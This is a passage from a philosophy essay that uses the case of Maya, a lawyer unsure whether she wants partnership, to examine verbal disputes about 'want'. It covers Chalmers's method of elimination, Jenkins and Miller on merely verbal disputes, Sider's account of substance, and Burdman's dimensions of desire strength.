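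If Ainslie is right, Maya will tend to leave the most important reward out of her log. She may write "a step towards partnership" when "an exciting moment in a long game" would be more accurate. To find the missing reward, she could ask herself how she would feel if promotion were certain. She could also check whether she makes things harder for herself, for example by starting important work so late that she might not finish it.

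All of this relies on introspection, but a person can't observe the learning signal itself. She can notice feelings and images that may accompany it, but many of them are slight. Byrnes says that whenever someone important to him praises one of his essays, he has an urge to re-read it. He realised only while writing about approval that he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph as he re-reads. Maya could easily miss something similar. She could also credit approval with an influence it didn't have. Participants in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments gave the causes that seemed plausible to them, and someone who has just read about Approval Reward will find approval a plausible cause of almost anything.

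Imagined approval is especially easy to find, because there is always somebody who might approve. Byrnes allows that the admired person can be a historical figure or even a cartoon character. If Maya left the law against the advice of everyone she knows, someone determined to find a source of approval could still say that she was trying to impress a heroine from a novel. The explanation is worth testing only if it specifies whose approval matters and what should happen if Maya stops admiring that person. Suppose she thinks the senior partner's approval motivates her, because she pictures him when she works late. Then she learns that he treats his staff badly, and she stops admiring him. If becoming a partner attracts her just as much a few months later, and she hasn't started imagining someone else's approval, his approval was probably not what motivated her.

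She could run a similar test on her mother's approval by not mentioning work on the phone for two months. If her mother's delight has been sustaining her interest, the learning rule implies that it should weaken, at least on Sundays. If it doesn't, she still can't rule out approval, since she may be looking forward to telling her mother everything at the end.

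## Whether the dispute is about facts or about words

Suppose Maya stops telling her mother about work and, over the next year, loses interest in becoming a partner. Her colleague Priya might say that Maya wanted partnership until her mother's praise stopped. Another colleague, Daniel, might say that she never wanted it and only believed that she should. Priya and Daniel have the same evidence, so it isn't obvious what they disagree about.

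William James described a similar quarrel in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk stays between them. Some people say that the man goes round the squirrel, and others deny it. James answered that the man does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone already knew how the man and the squirrel had moved, so separating the two meanings left nothing to argue about.

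### Barring the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression and the dispute arises wholly because of that. This is hard to check directly, since people can seldom say exactly what they mean by a word like "want". He therefore recommends a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Stop using the disputed word. Priya and Daniel would have to give up "want" and close substitutes such as "desire".
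2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, their dispute is not wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably is.

Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute between Priya and Daniel if agreeing that it was true, or that it was false, would lead them to agree about Maya. They may also disagree about whether the firm is well run, but settling that would not bring them closer to agreeing about Maya.

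Daniel claims that Maya doesn't want partnership but believes she should. Priya agrees that Maya believes she should want it, so they need to restate only the claim that she doesn't. The main theories of desire suggest questions to ask. The table gives two versions of the case.

| Question | First version: both observers | Second version: Priya | Second version: Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Maya work towards partnership? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
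| Does the thought of having it please her, or the thought of missing it distress her? | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Do reasons for it keep coming to mind? | Only when someone asks | Only when someone asks | Only when someone asks |
| What keeps her efforts going? | Her parents' approval | Progress towards partnership | Her parents' approval |
| Does she believe that partnership is good? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
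| What would she do if her parents no longer cared? | Ease off within a few months | Carry on as before | Ease off within a few months |

In the first version, Priya and Daniel agree on every line. Priya uses "want" for whatever a person is trying to get, and Daniel uses it only for things that attract her. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label, so they might speak of "want-1" and "want-2". They would then agree that Maya wants-1 partnership but doesn't want-2 it. If Priya still insisted that Maya *wants* it, Daniel could ask what depended on this. They could investigate which meaning is more common among English speakers, but watching Maya for another year wouldn't help resolve their disagreement.

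In the second version, they disagree about what Maya will do. They could bet on it without using the word "want". If her parents became absorbed in her brother's bakery and Maya was still volunteering for extra cases a year later, Priya would win. In the first version, any bet would have to be about what "want" means. Chalmers imagines a prize awarded only if the man goes round the squirrel. Everyone knows where he walked, so the judges would have to decide what the phrase means to award it.

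Even the second version of the dispute may be partly about words. Suppose Maya eases off and Priya concedes the bet, but adds that Maya did want partnership as a means to her parents' approval. Daniel never denied that she was pursuing it for that reason, so he and Priya now disagree only about whether to call that "wanting". I suspect most real quarrels about people like Maya mix factual and verbal disagreement, because the friends arguing have rarely compared their views on every line of such a table.

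The test's result holds for a particular pair of people, not for the sentence "Maya wants partnership" in general. Two other colleagues might use the same words to express a purely factual disagreement. Others may seem to agree but mean different things. If Priya and a senior partner both say that Maya wants partnership, but only the partner means that she would love the job, he may be surprised at how unhappy she is in it.

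"Partnership" can cause the same trouble as "want". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Nora wants tea, there is normally a fact about whether only drinking a cup soon would satisfy her, or whether owning one or drinking one some day would be enough. Similarly, Maya might want the day of the announcement or twenty years of a partner's work. Desires can also be conditional, and Maya may want partnership only if the hours improve. If Priya has the announcement in mind and Daniel the twenty years, barring "want" won't be enough, and they will have to repeat the test with "partnership".

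### Jenkins's rival account

Carrie Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, bases her definition on how people use words rather than what they believe about them. On this definition, which Miller (2022) quotes in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, two people are having a merely verbal dispute if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, don't disagree about its subject matter, and only appear to disagree because they use some part of language differently.

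The two accounts give the same verdict on the first version of Maya's case, but they can differ on other cases. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that Chalmers's account requires speakers to have beliefs about what their words mean. Evidence on language learning suggests that children can use words competently before they can make judgments about them. Suppose two small children argue about whether a third wants a toy. One means that she is reaching for it, and the other that she would enjoy it. On Jenkins's account, this can be a merely verbal dispute even if neither child has ever thought about the meaning of "want". Chalmers would have to say that they have unspoken beliefs about its meaning. He also offers a looser idea that avoids this requirement, that the dispute would end if the parties came to agree on the meaning.

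Miller objects that "subject matter" in Jenkins's definition is too vague. In his example, people in a pub are discussing American primary elections and drift into two conversations. Aidan says that Sanders won with 79.6 per cent of the vote, and Evan, overhearing, says that it was 69.8 per cent. Aidan means Alaska and Evan means Hawaii, and both are right. We can easily call this dispute merely verbal once we know which election each has in mind, but Jenkins's definition doesn't explain how to identify the subject matter in harder cases. Miller proposes replacing it with "common ground", meaning what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and believes that the others accept too. A dispute is merely verbal, roughly, if each person asserts something that is already common ground but the other doesn't recognise it.

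This vagueness matters for Priya and Daniel. If their subject is Maya, they don't disagree about it in the first version. If they are philosophers discussing desire, with Maya as an example, they may well disagree about their subject even though they agree about her. In an office conversation about whether to nominate her, the subject is presumably Maya.

Cohnitz points out that people can be wrong about how they themselves use a word. Someone may believe that he uses "bachelor" for all men, and someone else that she uses it for all unmarried people. By considering examples, they can discover that both had used it for unmarried men all along. Similarly, Priya may define wanting as trying to get. But if she hears about Gosling's man, who visits a depressed acquaintance with a sinking heart, she may agree that he didn't want to go. Then she and Daniel share more of the concept than their definitions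 suggest, and she has described it badly. If no example ever changes either of their minds, they probably do mean different things by "wanting".

Cohnitz also holds that people can't knowingly talk past each other. So if Priya and Daniel have noticed the two meanings and keep arguing, they must think something else is at stake.

### Whether there is a fact about what wanting is

Priya may reply that she and Daniel disagree about what wanting is, not about a word, and that his view is false. The best support for this reply is Schroeder's argument, based on the brain's reward system, that desire is a natural kind. If he is right, one account of desire is correct, and people could agree about all of Maya's feelings and actions and still be wrong about whether she has the desire.

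*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll 2021) explains a theory by Ted Sider that helps make this reply precise. According to Sider, a yes-or-no question lacks substance if it contains an expression with several possible meanings, each answer is true on at least one of them, and none of them matches the real divisions in nature better than the rest. "Is the pope a bachelor?" lacks substance because he is a bachelor if the word means any unmarried man, but not if a bachelor must also be eligible for marriage, and neither definition matches those divisions better than the other. "Was Kant a bachelor?" has substance because the answer is yes on both definitions.

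Suppose that the reward system marks a real division in nature, and that "trying to get" and "being attracted to" cut across it. Then "Does Maya want partnership?" could have a better and a worse answer, even in the first version. But Priya and Daniel might still mean different things by "want". Knoll argues that whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether a question has substance are logically independent. The first depends on how the speakers use their words, and the second on which meanings are available. So Schroeder's discovery, if it is one, would give Priya and Daniel a reason to adopt a new, shared use of "want", but their argument so far still wouldn't have been about Maya's reward system, which neither of them had mentioned.

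Chalmers would go further and ask what the word "desire" adds. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus may agree about whales and differ only over whether "fish" should mean animals that look and live a certain way or the kind that is useful in biology. Chalmers recommends that philosophers who claim to have found what something "really is" instead say which roles their candidate can play. Schroeder could say that reward-based learning explains a great deal about action, pleasure and attention, which would be just as important if nobody called that learning desire.

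The natural-kind argument has two further weaknesses. On Sider's theory, a possible meaning of a word must fit how people use it, at least roughly. "Bachelor" can't mean "fool", however natural a kind fools may be. Schroeder's theory may fit the use of "want" too poorly to qualify, since it allows for desires without any of the familiar signs. Also, if wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain, there may be two natural kinds rather than one. Priya's use of "want" would then be closer to the first and Daniel's to the second, and scientific evidence would have confirmed that they were talking about different things.

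Someone who takes attraction to be basic could also resist the verbal diagnosis by arguing that the dispute is "bedrock". This is Chalmers's term for a real disagreement that becomes impossible to state when a word is barred. For example, two people could agree about everything a mouse does and how its brain works but disagree about whether it is conscious, and they couldn't say what divided them without "conscious" and related words. Perhaps attraction is like this, and a full list of Maya's feelings, thoughts and actions would leave out whether partnership attracts her. This is possible but hard to believe, because it implies that two people could be alike in everything they do, feel and notice while partnership attracted only one of them. Chalmers thinks that bedrock disputes are rare, and compares most others to a dispute between people who agree on all of an object's other features but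 disagree about whether it is a car.

### What the label might settle

Words can matter even when the facts are clear. As Chalmers notes, whether an act counts as murder or a union as marriage makes a serious difference to people's lives, even though the question may in some sense be verbal. If Maya's firm had a rule that it nominates only lawyers who want to be partners, Priya and Daniel would have to settle what "want" means in the rule, which they could do by asking what the rule is for. If the firm is trying to avoid nominating people who will resign after a year, it needs to know how long Maya will stay, and the first version of the table suggests that this depends on her parents.

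Philosophers have attached more general consequences to the word, including one for welfare. On one theory, people's lives go well when they get what they desire. Whether partnership would benefit Maya then seems to depend on whether she desires it, so Priya, who would like to do her a favour, might have a good reason to care whether the word applies.

But Maya doesn't become better off because her colleagues agree to use a word more broadly. The important question is whether a person's life goes better when she gets whatever she is trying to get, or only when she gets what attracts her. Heathwood chooses the second answer, but Priya and Daniel may not both agree with him. If Priya thinks that success in any pursuit benefits a person, and Daniel thinks it does so only if what she pursues attracts her, they really disagree, even in the first version. But their disagreement is about what makes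 a life go well, and it would arise in anyone's case.

Ordinary language may provide some evidence here. Chalmers reasons that if people value something under a certain name, and the name turns out to refer to a particular state, this is a sign that they value that state. Nearly everyone thinks it is good, other things being equal, for people to get what they "want". If most of them turned out to mean attraction by that word, this would support Daniel's view, but only weakly, since they may be wrong about what is good, or may never have considered cases in which someone pursues a thing without being attracted to it, or is attracted to it without pursuing it.

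Reasons raise much the same issue. Suppose the firm offers Maya a case that would ruin her summer but improve her chances of promotion. If she wants to be a partner, she seems to have a reason to take it. If she only believes that she should want to be one, and her parents were wrong about what partners' lives are like, she may have none. Priya and Daniel can again ask which of Maya's states gives her a reason. Radioman's case suggests that a bare disposition to pursue partnership wouldn't, but that one combined with enjoyment might. They might find that they can't explain "has a reason" in simpler terms, and Chalmers suspects that "ought" is a bedrock word of this kind. If so, their disagreement about reasons could be real even though they had no neutral vocabulary for stating it, but it still wouldn't be about what "want" means.

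The argument that the label matters may seem strongest for responsibility. Suppose Maya misses her best friend's wedding to finish a brief. The friend might blame her more if she did it because she wanted to be a partner than if she did it because she thought she ought to become one. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument for blaming addicts less also depends on the label, and it fails on Pober's definition of desire.

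A small change in a definition can reverse the verdict, which is a reason to distrust this way of arguing about blame. Under either definition, the addict did the same thing, struggled just as much, and had the same chance of resisting. To decide how much to blame Maya, her friend needs to know whether Maya found it hard to stay away, whether she thought about how hurt her friend would be, and whether she approves of being someone who puts work first. Once the friend knows this, she doesn't also need to know whether the state behind Maya's choice counts as a "desire".

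The label can still have its own effects. Chalmers observes that words such as "torture" and "terrorism" change people's attitudes to an act, whatever distinctions philosophers draw. "You don't really want this" is a milder example. If Daniel says it to Maya, she may take him to mean that her ambition is fake and that fifteen years of work were a mistake. She might even give up a goal that would have suited her. Daniel could give her the same information without that suggestion by saying, "You work very hard for this, but you never seem to look forward to it."

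How people ought to use the word "want" depends on their purpose, and two people can use it differently without either being mistaken about desire. A friend advising Maya on her career may do well to keep "want" for what attracts her, because that is what Maya is most likely to overlook. A recruiter trying to predict who will still be at the firm in five years has more use for the broader sense.

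### Several things at once

The theories of desire may not compete. *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?* argues that the concept behind them is ambiguous, and if it is, a theory of motivation and a theory of attraction could both be true of what they describe. Chalmers expects this to be normal in philosophy. He would replace "What is belief?" with a list of the roles belief is supposed to play and the states that can play them, and he would treat most other disputed terms the same way. For desire, the roles might include explaining action, predicting disappointment, and identifying what would make someone's life better, and one state may not play them all.

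In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) defends a view of this kind about the strength of desires. He distinguishes how intensely a person feels a desire, how highly she values its object, how strongly it moves her to act, how long it lasts despite obstacles, and how often it comes back. A person may value something explicitly, by judging it good, or implicitly, as when it acts as a powerful reward in learning. Burdman argues that none of these dimensions is the true measure of strength, and that the relevant one depends on why we are asking.

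He supports this with cases in which the dimensions vary separately. Smokers report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon, which seems to change how the desire feels but not how much they want a cigarette. A father who is confident of seeing his daughter again may hardly feel his wish to see her while he is writing a paper, though he wants few things more. Someone who believes she can do nothing to end a war may find that her wish for peace returns whenever she sees the news but doesn't move her to act. And many addicts can resist any single craving but, on Burdman's reading of the evidence, give in largely because the cravings keep returning.

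Maya has often told Daniel that she would love to go home at six. The table uses invented details to compare that desire with her pursuit of partnership.

| Dimension | Partnership | Going home at six |
|---|---|---|
| Felt intensity | Faint | Strong by late afternoon |
| Explicit valuation | High | Modest |
| Power to move her | High, since she usually stays | Low |
| Persistence | Since she was fifteen, through several setbacks | Disappears when a case is interesting |
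| Recurrence | When the firm announces promotions | Nearly every day |

Priya, judging by what Maya does and how long she has done it, says that Maya wants partnership more than she wants to go home. Daniel, who sees Maya look at the clock every afternoon, says the reverse. On Burdman's view both are right, and a single ranking would leave out something that one of them has noticed.

Burdman answers the objection that this makes the idea of strength hopelessly unclear by suggesting that desires may have many dimensions, as many theorists now think emotions do. Fear involves a feeling, an evaluation and a readiness to act, and few people feel obliged to choose one of these as its essence. He admits that his view revises the ordinary concept a little, since people tend to assume that strength is one thing. He thinks a similar pluralism about desire itself is plausible, but he doesn't argue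 for it at length. Pluralism about strength doesn't by itself establish pluralism about desire, because a single kind of thing can have several measures, as a storm has both a wind speed and a rainfall.

Pluralism also can't make all the theories compatible. Some include claims about how the mind works, and these can conflict whatever anyone means by "desire". For example, if separate systems produce action, pleasure and attention, Schroeder is wrong that they have a common cause. Whether a judgment about reasons can move people to act by itself also doesn't depend on what the word means. Pluralism only removes the further argument about which of the states involved should be called "desire".

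### Neither wanting it nor not wanting it

Separating the senses of "want" won't always produce a clear answer. Maya might look forward to partnership for a few weeks and then find the idea dreary for a few more. She might accept one senior partner's help and forget to answer another's email. Daniel uses "want" only for attraction, but even he couldn't simply say that she wants partnership or that she doesn't.

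Schwitzgebel's borderline cases of belief suggest that there may be no correct yes-or-no answer here, and holistic theories of desire allow the same conclusion. This differs from ambiguity, where the answer is yes in one sense and no in another, as in the first version of the table. In a borderline case, neither answer is correct even after everyone has agreed on a sense.

Either simple answer would mislead the partners. If Daniel told them that Maya wanted the job, they would expect her to seize the next opportunity, but if he said she didn't, they might stop offering. He would do better to say that her interest comes and goes, and that they should ask her again in a month.

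Whether Maya wants partnership need not have a definite answer, even though she must either put her name forward or not. People often make definite choices when their feelings are divided, so signing the form wouldn't show that she had clearly wanted partnership the day before. Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so that there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall. If they are right, Maya is on one side of a hidden line between wanting and not wanting. Chalmers replies, in the case of "tall", that nothing important depends on where the line is once we know the person's height. The same seems true of Maya once her colleagues know how she acts and feels from week to week.

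A more practical worry is that people can use "it's in between" as an excuse for not finding out. Priya and Daniel might say this after a month in which they saw Maya only at meetings. If they paid closer attention, they might notice that partnership seems dreary to her only in the weeks when she prepares the department's budget, and that she looks forward to it whenever she has a case in court. She would then clearly want one part of a partner's job and clearly dislike another, and they would have mistaken this for a half-hearted desire for the whole job.
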